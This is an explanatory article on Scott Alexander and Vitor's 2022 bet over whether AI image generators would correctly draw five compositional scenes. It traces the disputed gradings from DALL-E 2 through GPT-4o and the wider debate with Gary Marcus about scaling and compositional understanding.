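# Scott Alexander and Vitor's 2022 bet on whether image generators would learn to follow compositional prompts

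## What Alexander and Vitor disagreed about, and the terms they set

An image generator is an AI model that turns a written description, or prompt, into a picture. By the spring of 2022 the best ones could imitate almost any artistic style, but they often muddled scenes that required several people, animals and objects to be arranged in a particular way. In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader who went by Vitor that by June 2025 a model would correctly draw at least three of five such scenes. Alexander claimed victory in September 2022, withdrew the claim after outside raters disagreed, and won in June 2025, as he reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025).

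Alexander and Vitor bet a small stake on a broader disagreement about how to fix image generators' mistakes with compositional prompts. Alexander thought ordinary progress would soon fix them, especially scaling, which means adding data, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and computing power without changing the basic method. Vitor thought a real fix would take something close to human-level AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who was not a party to the bet, had argued a position close to Vitor's for years and became the main critic of Alexander's conclusions.

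### Binding errors in DALL-E 2

Compositionality means that the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and how they are related. People who have never seen a fox wearing lipstick still understand from the phrase "a fox wearing lipstick" that the lipstick goes on the fox. A picture has a binding error when it contains the right elements but attaches a property or object to the wrong one. For example, if the prompt asks for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the picture might show the lipstick on the astronaut.

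Alexander ran into the problem when he used a friend's access to DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had announced in April 2022, to design stained-glass panels on the virtues of rationality. He described the attempt in *A Guide To Asking Robots To Design Stained Glass Windows*, on Astral Codex Ten. The panel of Charles Darwin studying finches came out well. For the virtue of scholarship, he wanted Alexandra Elbakyan, who created the pirate research library Sci-Hub, standing in a library with the site's mascot, a raven with a key in its mouth. DALL-E 2 didn't attempt the key in any of the pictures he showed. It also got the style wrong, drawing a library with a window in it instead of a stained-glass picture of a library.

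Adding an object to a prompt could also change the rest of the scene. When Alexander added a moose to a panel of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, Brahe began to look a little like Santa Claus, and when he changed the moose to a reindeer, Brahe appeared in a red and white cap. A later post, *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), gives a plainer example, in which Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right, all on a green table. DALL-E 2 produced most of the shapes and colours and put the sphere on the cube more often than chance, but it could not reliably match each shape with the right colour and position.

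OpenAI's researchers had already seen this with just two objects. Ramesh, Dhariwal, Nichol and colleagues (2022) reported in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* that DALL-E 2 struggled with "a red cube on top of a blue cube" more than GLIDE, a comparable OpenAI model, did. DALL-E 2 draws its picture from a CLIP embedding, a list of numbers that summarises an image or a caption, and they suspected that this embedding does not explicitly record which attribute goes with which object. When they converted pictures into embeddings and back, colours often switched between objects.

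### Alexander's case for a quick fix

Alexander ended the stained-glass post by saying he would not call the problems inherent to AI art. He guessed that "a slightly better language model would solve most of them" and expected them to go away "with a few months of future research."

The guess had technical support. If one component of DALL-E 2 caused the trouble, replacing that component might fix it. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), Google's paper on its Imagen model, reported that pictures matched their prompts better with each increase in the size of the text encoder, the part that converts the prompt into numbers. Enlarging the part that draws the pictures helped much less. These were average gains, so they didn't show whether a large enough encoder would eliminate binding errors.

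Alexander relied instead on the record of earlier predictions. In January 2020 Marcus had published a list of simple prompts that defeated GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that continues whatever text a user gives it. When a prompt described two trophies on a table and someone adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten (2022), Alexander tried nine of these prompts on the latest version of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. He counted between five and seven correct answers, depending on how strictly they were judged. GPT-3 gave the total number of trophies as three, and it gave Greek as the language of a person who grew up in Mykonos, where GPT-2 had given Creole. Alexander also tried a similar example alongside each prompt, to check that OpenAI had not simply patched the model to handle Marcus's examples.

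He then repeated the exercise with six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, taken from an August 2020 article by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In one, someone absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. The original GPT-3 had continued the story with the drinker's death, while the newer version had the drinker take a sip to see whether the taste had suffered. Alexander gave the newer version 4.5 out of six, including half a point for its response to a prompt about a lawyer who wears a bathing suit to court. He reasoned that if every published flaw disappeared within a year or two, DALL-E 2's probably would too.

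Davis found a real flaw in Alexander's method, which was that Alexander had retested only the prompts the older models got wrong and so could not have noticed any that had got worse. A language model's answers also vary from run to run, so some failures will turn into successes on a second try even if the model hasn't improved. Marcus reported in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022) that Davis retested all the questions from the 2020 article and found a smaller improvement, with some answers getting worse. This makes the scores a weaker measure of how much GPT-3 had improved, but it does less to undermine Alexander's narrower point that a published failure is a poor guide to what the next model will be unable to do.

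Alexander did not think he had refuted Marcus. He compared the situation to ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot. A programmer could fix any one of its silly habits, and a critic could still say, correctly, that the improved version had nothing like human intelligence. He wrote that Marcus might be right that the GPT models were at least one scientific revolution away from real intelligence, though Alexander suspected otherwise.

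### The case that something was missing

Vitor argued in the comments under the stained-glass post on Astral Codex Ten that DALL-E 2's central problem was its inability to handle meaning "in ways requiring an actual internal world model." A world model is an internal representation of things and how they relate, which a system can use to work out what a sentence requires. He thought language models had the same weakness and did well only when the request was vague and open to interpretation, as with poetry. "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me," he wrote. A problem is AI-complete if solving it would be as hard as building a general human-level intelligence.

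The best argument for this view starts from the fact that a model can get many pictures right without following the sentence. Astronauts ride horses in plenty of pictures and stories, so a model that has learned which things go together can draw an astronaut riding a horse from the two nouns alone. Only an unusual arrangement shows whether the model followed the sentence. In *Horse rides astronaut* (2022), Marcus pointed to four failed attempts by Imagen to draw a horse riding an astronaut. A Google scientist then got the picture by wording the prompt differently. Marcus concluded that Imagen could draw the scene, so the fault had to lie in the connection between the words and the image. He added that models of this kind treat a phrase as a string and never work out its grammatical structure, so he saw no reason to expect them to respect it. Google would not let him try Imagen, so he relied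 on other people's examples, and he acknowledged that his analysis could be wrong.

Alexander also attributed the fault to the language side in his guess about a better language model. He and Vitor disagreed about whether a larger model of the same general kind could fix it.

In his reply to *My Bet*, Marcus accepted that the chance of a right answer to any given example had gone up. But he thought the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world", remained, and that anyone who looked would keep finding new failures. He offered to bet that he and Davis could break GPT-4 in many ways within a day of getting access. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, on Astral Codex Ten, because he also expected them to succeed. He had predicted that particular minor flaws would go away with the next update.

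This reflected a disagreement about what a world model is. Alexander suspected that people build theirs out of ever deeper layers of pattern-matching, and that a large enough network might do the same. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether a child who made such mistakes lacked a world model. He described himself as "close to 50-50" on the theory. He also gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive without another paradigm shift, implying a 60% chance that it would need one. Marcus put the chance that it would need one at 90% in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022). They differed more on whether the shift would involve symbol manipulation, the explicit handling of rules and propositions. Marcus gave this an 80% chance and reckoned that Alexander gave it 34%.

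### The terms

Alexander first offered to bet $100 on a single prompt, the woman in the library with the raven, to be settled before 2025. He noted that this allowed more time than the "few months" he had called possible, but probably less than Vitor thought general intelligence would take. A win near the deadline would therefore not support Alexander's original forecast of a few months.

Vitor was interested but wanted to think about whether the test got at what he saw as the core issue. He then proposed a broader version that required success on three out of five prompts of similar complexity, in different domains and with different ways of stacking concepts. Alexander then wrote the five prompts.

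| Style | Scene | Where a model could slip |
|---|---|---|
| Stained glass | A woman in a library; on her shoulder sits a raven that has a key in its mouth | The key and the raven in the wrong places; a glass window inside the library |
| Oil painting | A factory, where a man looks at a cat in a top hat | The hat on the man |
| Digital art | A child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail | The bell around the llama's neck |
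| 3D render | An astronaut in space, holding a fox that wears lipstick | The lipstick on the astronaut |
| Pixel art | A farmer inside a cathedral, holding a red basketball | The farmer outside; the ball in its usual orange |

On 1 June 2025, Alexander and Vitor would give the prompts to whichever available image generator Alexander judged best. Either could use his own access or persuade someone else to help. The model would make ten images per prompt, the number DALL-E 2 produced by default. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images had the scene "correct in every particular". Otherwise Vitor would win.

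If they disagreed about the pictures, Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who had written about scaling, would judge. If Gwern declined, someone called Cassander would judge, and failing that they would "figure something else out". If nobody gave them access to the best model, they would look at the developer's public demonstrations, which Alexander expected to be rigged, and neither would pay unless they agreed that one of them was obviously right.

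Under the terms in the original comment, the loser would pay the winner $100, and Alexander asked Vitor for that amount in 2025. Surge AI, the data-labelling company whose raters examined Alexander's pictures in September 2022, incorrectly put his winnings at $3,000.

### How demanding the pass rule was

Ten tries per prompt make a large difference. Suppose that each image has a 10% chance of being entirely correct, that the images are independent of one another and that the five prompts are equally hard. All ten images fail with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, so a prompt passes with probability

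p = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

The chance of passing at least three prompts out of five is then

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.34 + 0.31 + 0.12 ≈ 0.77.

A model that gets 10% of images right would have about a 77% chance of winning the bet for Alexander. With a single image per prompt, that chance would be less than 1%. Under the actual terms, it would fall to about 32% for a model that gets 5% of images right and rise to 99% for one that gets 20% right.

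Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, objected that no schoolchild gets ten tries at every exam question. Whether that leniency matters depends on what one wants to measure. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, had earlier called the best of ten a reasonable measure for a tool that offers candidate pictures to a graphic artist, but asked for a much higher standard in safety-critical uses. They gave DALL-E 2 fourteen difficult prompts. On five of them at least one of the ten images was fully right, and on none were all ten right. DALL-E 2 could therefore already meet the one-in-ten standard on some prompts before the bet began, though Alexander scored it at zero on the bet's five scenes.

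Requiring every detail to be correct, on the other hand, makes the test harder. The raven scene has about seven requirements: the style, the woman, the library, the raven, its place on her shoulder, the key, and the key's place in the raven's mouth. If a model met each of them 72% of the time, independently, only about 10% of its images would meet all seven, and most would fail despite looking nearly right.

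Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. Marcus and colleagues noticed that all ten images for a caption shared one artistic style, though the caption had not specified any. If a model makes the same mistake on a prompt every time, nine more attempts add very little to the chance of success, and the true chance of winning could be well below 77%.

### What the terms left open

Alexander and Vitor set a date for the test but did not say whether a model that passed earlier would end the bet. This omission mattered within three months, when Alexander claimed he had already won.

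They also set no rules for changing the prompts. Imagen would not draw people, so in September 2022 Alexander replaced the humans with robots. At the time he called the robot a "not-in-the-original-bet demand" and judged the farmer picture leniently because of it. In 2025 he wrote that he and Vitor had agreed to the substitution, but it is not in the original terms.

A reader asked in the same comment thread whether odd but grammatical readings would count, such as a man in a top hat looking at a bare-headed cat. Surge AI's raters later found the top-hat prompt ambiguous too. The intended reading is easy to guess, but "correct in every particular" gave the judge no rule for such cases, or for how red a basketball had to be.

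Finally, the five scenes were on a public blog for three years before the test, and the terms did not require prompts of similar difficulty that nobody had published before the developer trained the model. The scenes, or pictures people had made of them, could therefore end up in a model's training data. This data contamination could make success on those five a poor guide to success on others. Marcus had raised the same possibility about his own published GPT examples in June 2022, when he pointed out that OpenAI kept its training sets secret.

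## Who had won, and when: the gradings from 2022 to 2025

Alexander wanted to settle the bet before June 2025. In *Open Thread 237*, one of his blog's weekly discussion posts, he asked readers in 2022 to help him test some prompts on Imagen or Parti, both Google image generators, "in order to resolve a bet." He announced on 12 September that he had won, according to Scene Wiki's *Google Imagen*, a page in an archive of the blog. Outside raters disagreed, and the scores of later models also depended on who was grading.

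| Date | Model | Grader | Prompts passed, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Parti | Alexander | 2 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 (cat, llama, farmer) |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI, ten raters | 1 clearly (cat); even split on the llama |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI, five raters | 2 (cat, farmer) |
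| January 2024 | Midjourney | Surge AI, five raters | 0 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander, looking back in July 2025 | 3 (cat, llama, farmer) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won | 5 |

### Alexander's early claim

The public could not use Imagen or Parti in 2022, so Alexander needed someone at Google to run the prompts. After Marcus's headline suggested that Google had tricked Alexander, he explained in *Open Thread 242* that an employee had got permission from their bosses and run the prompts exactly as he asked. He insisted that any fault was his own. Google sent ten images per prompt. Alexander published four from each set, always including the one he thought best, and wrote that the other six didn't change much.

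On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave Imagen three out of five prompts and Parti two. DALL-E 2 got zero, as did Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had announced in August. He forgot to test Midjourney, another popular image generator. Parti got a third prompt right on its eleventh image, but Alexander did not count it because the limit was ten.

Alexander was more flexible about what counted as correct. He thought Imagen had the cat and the llama right, and he accepted the robot that stood in for the farmer because it wore a little hat. He argued that Imagen drew robots well, so it would have drawn a farmer equally well if he had asked for just a farmer, though this was a guess. He failed DALL-E 2's picture for the same prompt, which put the farmer in front of the cathedral, but wrote that he would have passed it if he were being kind.

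He failed Imagen on the other two scenes, although he saw some improvement. Imagen did better than DALL-E 2 at making the picture itself look like stained glass, and he thought it had at least recognised that the lipstick belonged on the fox.

### Surge AI's raters disagree

Many of Alexander's commenters thought he had declared victory too soon. Edwin Chen of Surge AI then had ten of the company's raters judge whether each picture accurately represented its prompt.

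Nine of the ten raters accepted the best cat picture, and seven accepted each of two others. The one rater who rejected the best picture thought it didn't look like an oil painting or much like a factory. The raters split five to five on the best llama picture. Some of those who rejected it thought the object at the llama's rear was a globe, some weren't sure whether it was attached to the llama or held by the robot, and some thought the rider looked more like a teenager than a child. Raters objected to another llama picture because the bell was on the llama's rump, not its tail.

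None of the raters thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. They also didn't think the robot was inside a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked more orange than red to them. The raven and fox scenes failed too, as they had when Alexander graded them.

Surge AI wrongly listed the best llama picture among those that a majority had accepted, when the vote was five out of ten, but it concluded that only the cat clearly passed. Even with the llama, Alexander would have had only two of the three prompts he needed. He would also have needed the farmer, where his argument was weakest.

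The raters seem to have worked from the pictures on the blog, and Surge AI acknowledged that Alexander might have had sharper versions. A sharper picture might have shown lipstick on the fox, but most raters also didn't think that picture was quite a 3D render, and Alexander had already judged it a failure. More detail might also have settled whether the llama had a bell or a globe, but it probably wouldn't have made the robot look like a farmer.

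In a separate test, twenty raters compared pictures from Imagen and DALL-E without knowing which model had made them. They preferred Imagen on the raven, llama and cat prompts and DALL-E on the fox and farmer prompts. Alexander had given DALL-E zero successes and Imagen three, including the farmer. The test doesn't regrade the bet, since a rater could prefer one set of pictures without thinking that any of them was right, and some raters also considered style. But it makes the gap between the two models look smaller than Alexander's scores did.

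### Why the same pictures got different scores

The raters read "correct in every particular" more strictly than Alexander did. He asked whether the picture had roughly the right thing in roughly the right place, so a bell near a tail and a robot in a hat could pass. The raters checked each detail, and they had the better case on the wording of the terms. Vitor would have had to agree to any allowance for the robot farmer.

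Knowing the prompt also affects what people see. Surge AI showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody mentioned a farmer, a cathedral, lipstick or a bell on a tail. One person said the llama's bell was around its neck, and another said it was hanging from the snout. People took the key in the library scene for a cane or an umbrella. Several noticed that the fox was standing on the astronaut's hand. The man who wrote the company's post had missed this because he expected the astronaut to be holding the fox.

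This guessing test was harder than the bet, since people describing a picture leave things out. Nobody described the robot as looking at the cat or the setting as a factory, yet most raters accepted the cat pictures once they knew the prompt. But the test does show why the first grader should not have been someone who knew what he hoped to find. Alexander had $100 and a public prediction at stake, and he chose which four images his readers saw. To his credit, he published the pictures with his reasons, so others could check them.

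The top-hat prompt was also ambiguous. The raters recognised that the hat might belong on the robot or on the cat, and one thought DALL-E's pictures were much better if it belonged on the robot and Imagen's if it belonged on the cat. DALL-E evidently still put hats on robots, even though a robot in a top hat is a less familiar sight than a man in one. This gives some reason to doubt that replacing the man with a robot made the scene easier.

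Surge AI sells human evaluation of AI models and used its post to promote the service, so a case in which its raters corrected a well-known blogger was good publicity. It still leaned toward Alexander's view that image generators would learn to follow compositional prompts. It said it was optimistic about AI and predicted that future models would soon get all five prompts right.

Alexander had claimed that three of the pictures matched. In his retraction, which Scene Wiki's *Edwin Chen* reproduces, he wrote that most people in the survey thought one or two did. He added the claim to his public list of mistakes and wrote, "Sorry to Vitor and others."

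### DALL-E 3 falls one prompt short

Alexander's yearly forecasting contest included a question on whether any model would meet the bet's conditions by the end of 2023. To settle it, Surge AI tested Midjourney and DALL-E 3, OpenAI's successor to DALL-E 2, in January 2024. This time the company generated the images itself, ten per prompt from each model, and five raters judged them. It went back to the original wording of the prompts, which included people.

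None of Midjourney's 50 images were correct. DALL-E 3 passed two prompts. Nine of its ten cat pictures were right, and the raters now agreed that the hat most likely belonged on the cat. Two of its ten farmer pictures passed, although the ball in both could have been more obviously red. None of its llama, raven or fox pictures passed. The bell was never near the tail, and the key was never in the raven's mouth.

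DALL-E 3 got 11 of its 50 images right, or 22%. If the five prompts had been equally hard and the images independent of one another, a model with that success rate would have had a more than 99% chance of passing at least three prompts. DALL-E 3 failed because nine of its 11 correct images were of the cat, and it got none right in ten attempts each at the llama, the raven and the fox.

The fox prompt decided the outcome, and two of its pictures came close to passing. Surge AI expected people to dispute them, so it asked staff who write detailed image prompts to describe both without telling them what the pictures were meant to show. In the first, they saw a fox floating in front of the astronaut rather than being held, and one of them mentioned its red lipstick. In the second, the astronaut was holding the fox, but instead of lipstick one person saw a cherry coming out of its mouth and another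 saw its tongue. A more generous grader could have passed either one, which would have given Alexander the three prompts he needed.

Forecasters had expected Alexander to win. He later reported on Astral Codex Ten that prediction markets had given him a 62% chance. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) lists a community forecast of 90% on a question with 85 forecasters. Some market users were furious at the ruling. One asked, "Are you kidding me?" and another insulted Chen by name.

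The forecasters could reasonably argue that Chen was too strict about the fox, but they had little reason to complain that the result depended on his judgement. The Metaculus question was whether a model would win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", so they had to predict his standards as well as the models' abilities, and he had already shown in 2022 how closely he read the prompts. Alexander did not contest the ruling, and in *Open Thread 311* he passed on Chen's verdict that the models were "not quite there."

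### Imagen 3 and the missing grader

A member of a Discord chat group claimed that a Google model had passed in September 2024. He hadn't posted the pictures publicly and couldn't remember all the details, so there was nothing to grade.

A better-documented claim, for Google's Imagen 3, dates from December 2024. The person who ran the prompts looked at only four images for each, and a content filter blocked some of those, but he counted four passes out of five, failing only the raven scene. When Alexander reviewed the bet on Astral Codex Ten in July 2025, he scored what appear to be the same pictures and passed three. He agreed about the cat and the farmer, and he thought the bell was finally on the llama's tail. But he found no lipstick on the fox, and he rejected the raven picture because it wasn't stained glass.

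Three was enough to win, and Imagen 3 had reached it with fewer than half the permitted attempts. But Alexander was more cautious about this result than he had been about Imagen's in 2022. He tried to reach Chen for confirmation, got no answer and let the bet run to its deadline. A model may therefore have met the pass rule about six months early, but no outside grader ruled on it.

### GPT-4o settles the bet

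A reader helped Alexander obtain pictures that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model available through ChatGPT, generated on 1 June 2025. He scored them five out of five. GPT-4o had used only the first of its ten tries at each prompt. Alexander gave the model's release date as May 2025, but OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024 and its image generation in March 2025.

Alexander also changed his mind about the earlier rounds. He wrote that the judges now seemed right to have dismissed the older models, which had got some scenes right by coincidence.

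Gwern, the judge named in the original terms, agreed that Alexander had clearly won. He thought the images looked correct. He was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, and people allow for the light in a scene when they judge an object's colour, an effect called colour constancy. The raters at Surge AI had been stricter, objecting to orange-looking balls in both 2022 and 2024.

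Some readers on Astral Codex Ten still disputed the perfect score. One thought the ball was plainly orange and said a human artist would have made it clearly red. Another pointed out that the dark lines in the stained-glass picture, which should represent the metal strips between pieces of glass, often didn't connect. That reader also doubted that the fox had a proper snout and suggested a score of four out of five. A third thought the factory looked more like a boiler room but agreed that Alexander had won.

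These objections cast some doubt on the score of five. They cast much less doubt on the win, because a grader would have to reject three of the five scenes to reverse it, and GPT-4o would then have had nine more attempts at each. Marcus thought Alexander was concluding far too much from the result, but he accepted in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had a strong case for saying he had won the specific bet.

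### Vitor's concession and complaints

Alexander published his victory post, which included Gwern's ruling, before he heard from Vitor. Under the terms, Gwern was to judge only if the two disagreed, and Alexander had not asked whether they did. Vitor then conceded in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. He thought the terms had been on the right track but the examples had been a bit too easy.

Vitor was angry mostly about September 2022, when Alexander announced that the bet was over without contacting him first. Vitor woke up to hundreds of comments treating it as settled. He pointed out that he had no large blog or company behind him and found it hard to push back against that pressure. His first response was mild, but he came to feel that Alexander had used him as a prop for blog posts while saving the real discussion for better-known people. He also wrote that when Alexander retracted the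 claim, he apologised to "a bunch of famous people" but never to him.

The 2022 retraction includes the words "Sorry to Vitor and others", so Vitor was wrong if he meant that Alexander had left him out altogether. But that was a brief public apology for a mistaken claim, and Alexander did not mention that he had announced the bet's result without asking Vitor.

They also gave conflicting accounts of the robot substitution. Alexander said they had agreed on it. Vitor replied that they never had and that Alexander had simply done it. After Vitor's comment, Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 390* that he had "slightly shifted terms to deal with model limitations" without consulting Vitor, which supports Vitor's account.

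In the same post Alexander accepted the rest of the complaint. He said he had published the first victory claim, the retraction, the apology and the second victory claim without consulting Vitor. He called this bad behaviour towards a real person he had made a real bet with, and apologised. The robots did not affect the final result, because GPT-4o drew the people that the original prompts asked for.

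## Whether passing the test shows compositional understanding

Alexander, Vitor and Marcus all accept that GPT-4o's pictures won the bet, but they disagree about how much more the pictures show. A model that can draw these five scenes might still fail on new scenes of similar difficulty. Even if it can draw those, it might fail when a prompt has more parts or stranger ones. Mastering compositionality would mean being able to combine parts in general.

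Alexander opened his victory post on Astral Codex Ten by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality", which is much broader than the terms he and Vitor wrote. He thought the models could handle new scenes of similar difficulty. But later in the post he showed a prompt that GPT-4o failed, so he wasn't claiming that it could combine parts as well as a person can. Marcus accepted that GPT-4o could draw the five scenes and some others, but denied that it had any general mastery. Vitor also thought AI was still very far from "truly solving the issue".

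### Understanding as deeper pattern-matching

Alexander still believed, as he had in 2022, that pattern-matching could reach any kind of real understanding. He argued that people call it understanding once a model can match patterns as deep as those humans can match. He conceded that humans are still much better at a certain kind of "mental agency", but considered this a large difference in degree.

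Alexander's evidence was that critics kept naming things they said AI could never do without real understanding, and AI kept doing them. This counts against the critics' forecasts, but it doesn't show that AI succeeded by pattern-matching. Someone who thinks a model needs an internal world model could reply that GPT-4o had acquired one. The pictures can't settle whether it had, because they would look the same in either case.

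GPT-4o failed on a prompt for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a red basketball under its arm and reading a newspaper whose headline announces Alexander's victory, with a raven on its shoulder holding a key in its mouth. GPT-4o drew the raven so far from the fox's neck that readers argued about whether it was on the shoulder. Most of these elements came from the bet. GPT-4o had drawn the fox's lipstick, the basketball and the raven with its key in separate pictures, but it made a mistake when it had to combine them all in one.

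Alexander guessed that the model was like a person trying to remember a long prompt after hearing it once. He compared this to arithmetic, where models could multiply two-digit numbers "in their head" but not three-digit ones, much like people. He admitted that he couldn't prove this, and that the model has the prompt in front of it the whole time. He expected the problem to go away once a model could plan a picture, draw part of it, check the prompt and then draw the rest.

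Some readers got better results with the same scene. One first asked ChatGPT to rewrite the prompt in more detail, and the resulting picture impressed another reader. Someone else reported that Flux, an image generator released in August 2024, drew the scene perfectly on the first try. These were informal trials with no independent grading. But if the Flux report is right, at least one image generator of the time could draw the scene, so GPT-4o's failure is weak evidence of any general limit.

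### Marcus's case against "mastered"

Marcus accused Alexander of a motte and bailey, which means proving a modest claim and then acting as if you had proved a much more ambitious one. He said he had stayed out of the bet in 2022 because he thought it was stupid. He argued that generative models can memorise anything, and that developers can create extra training data to fix any known problem without finding a general solution.

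He also pointed out that different internal mechanisms can produce the same output, so a correct picture is weak evidence of how the model made it. Inferring mastery of compositionality from success on some prompts also assumes that what is true of a part is true of the whole.

Five prompts are a small sample. A model that drew 55% of such scenes correctly on the first try would get all five right about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05), and one that drew two-thirds of them correctly would do so about 13% of the time. GPT-4o's perfect score suggests that it usually succeeds on scenes like these, but it doesn't show that failures are rare.

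As a counterexample, Marcus asked GPT-4o to line up five characters on a stage in a set order. The prompt listed a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor with a bicycle that had no wheels. GPT-4o failed all four times. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus wrote that he found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour. He also reported a success, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and said GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2.

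One clear failure refutes a claim of complete mastery. But Marcus's examples don't establish his further claim that GPT-4o did well on prompts people had already discussed and less well on others. The stage prompt is newer than Alexander's prompts, but it is also much harder, with at least 13 requirements compared with about seven for the raven scene. The frisbee prompt is closer to Alexander's in difficulty, and GPT-4o got it right. Marcus was also looking for failures, so his examples don't show how often GPT-4o fails.

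He ended by offering Alexander another bet and predicting that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limitations inherent in large language models.

Vitor still thought he had identified one of the main weaknesses of current AI, though he said he didn't hold the view that models are mere "stochastic parrots". He hadn't followed image generators closely, so he used examples from text. He wrote that models had trouble following several instructions at once, especially when the instructions conflicted and each applied to only a small part of the text. He had recently asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to add a small feature to a script. It explained each change clearly, then returned a script that was about half the length of the original and didn't run. Claude failed to combine "add this" with "keep everything else", but a model could also drop half a script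 because it handles long outputs badly, so the example doesn't clearly isolate a problem with compositionality.

### How Marcus's examples fared on newer models

Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, tested GPT-4o on 17 prompts that he and Marcus had first tried on DALL-E 2 in 2022. He allowed three attempts at each and described what was wrong after every failure. In November 2024, ChatGPT failed on 11 of the 17. In July 2025, it failed on only four of those 11, and most of its mistakes were much closer to what he wanted.

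GPT-4o could now draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin with no bridge. It could not replace an aeroplane's wings with an eagle's, because it kept the ordinary wings as well. When Davis asked for a bicycle with no wheels, it left the front wheel on at first, and it never got the chain right.

OpenAI released the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. It has a "thinking" mode with built-in reasoning, according to Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine* (2026). Marcus, in *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, found several mistakes in a bicycle diagram the model had labelled, including a large rear gear marked as the rear brake. He then asked for a taller than average tandem with a rack and panniers, and got one with a rear handlebar shaped like a saddle. He granted that the average person couldn't complete that task either. Someone could understand every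 word of the prompt and still not know where a tandem's brakes go, so the task tests knowledge of bicycles more than compositionality.

A simpler prompt gives Marcus better support. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher asks each new image generator for a spider missing its left front leg. ChatGPT Images 2.0 removed the wrong leg, and his attempts to correct it produced a spider with five legs.

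The same model did well on a harder version of Marcus's 2022 example of a horse riding an astronaut. Willison (2026) posted its picture of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. This test and the spider are informal, but their results are consistent with the errors Marcus described in the stage picture, which involved the number of arms, heads and wheels, not who was carrying what.

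### Whether GPT-4o had seen the answers

Several readers raised the possibility of data contamination, and Alexander appears to have replied. He didn't think the bet was important enough for a company to train a model on it. He noted that only AI models had ever made pictures of the scenes, and he doubted that written discussion could help a model draw them. One reader replied that newer models learn from text and images together, so a comment saying that the lipstick belongs on the fox might help.

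Some of the AI pictures were correct, though, including DALL-E 3's cats and farmers from January 2024, so GPT-4o could have learned from those. This explains the raven and the fox less well, because neither Surge AI nor Alexander had found a correct picture of either scene before GPT-4o. OpenAI could have commissioned some, but nobody has produced evidence that it did. Davis's results also suggest that publishing a prompt does not quickly lead to a fix, since ChatGPT still failed on 11 of the 17 prompts two years after he and Marcus first tried them.

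The best reply to the contamination objection would be success on new prompts. Alexander apparently told one reader he had confirmed that the models did about as well on other prompts of the same difficulty, but he gave no prompts or scores. Readers tried a few themselves:

- One suggested a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, and found the resulting picture convincing.
- Another changed two of Marcus's 2022 examples. ChatGPT correctly stacked a purple sphere on a red block on a blue cube, with a white cylinder nearby, and it drew a horse riding a cowboy.
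- The same reader got many errors when asking for a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch that showed 3:20. Others could not get clock hands to move from about ten past ten, where they usually sit in advertisements.

These trials were also informal. The successes make it less likely that GPT-4o had memorised Alexander's scenes. The clock example shows that a short prompt can still be hard when it asks for something that almost never appears in pictures.

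### What a controlled test would need

A better test would use prompts written after the model's training had ended and kept private until the model had drawn them. The testers would match each new prompt to one of Alexander's by number of objects, number of relations and strangeness. They would give the old and new prompts the same number of attempts, and graders would not know which were which. A much lower score on the new prompts would point to contamination. The test would also need far more than five prompts. If a model passed 100 out of 100, one could be fairly confident that it would pass at least 97% of similar ones.

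Checking for repeated prompts is not enough. *UniEvo-VL* (2026), a paper on training models to improve on their own outputs, reports that none of its training prompts matched any of the 553 in GenEval, a popular test of image generators. For the harder GenEval 2, its developers wrote 50,000 practice prompts and kept the official 800 for the final test. Keeping the prompts separate prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still get a great deal of practice at one type of question, which Marcus's worry about extra training data also covers.

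Researchers who train their own models can control the training data. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers left out certain combinations and then prompted the models for them. Accuracy on the missing combinations rose with the amount of training data and fell as the researchers left out more combinations. The models were best at giving objects the right attributes and worst at spatial relations. So they could combine familiar parts in new ways, but less reliably when they had been trained on fewer combinations. This fits both Alexander's view that the difference is one of degree and Marcus's view that success on some combinations doesn't carry over to all of them.

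### How often image generators get complex scenes right

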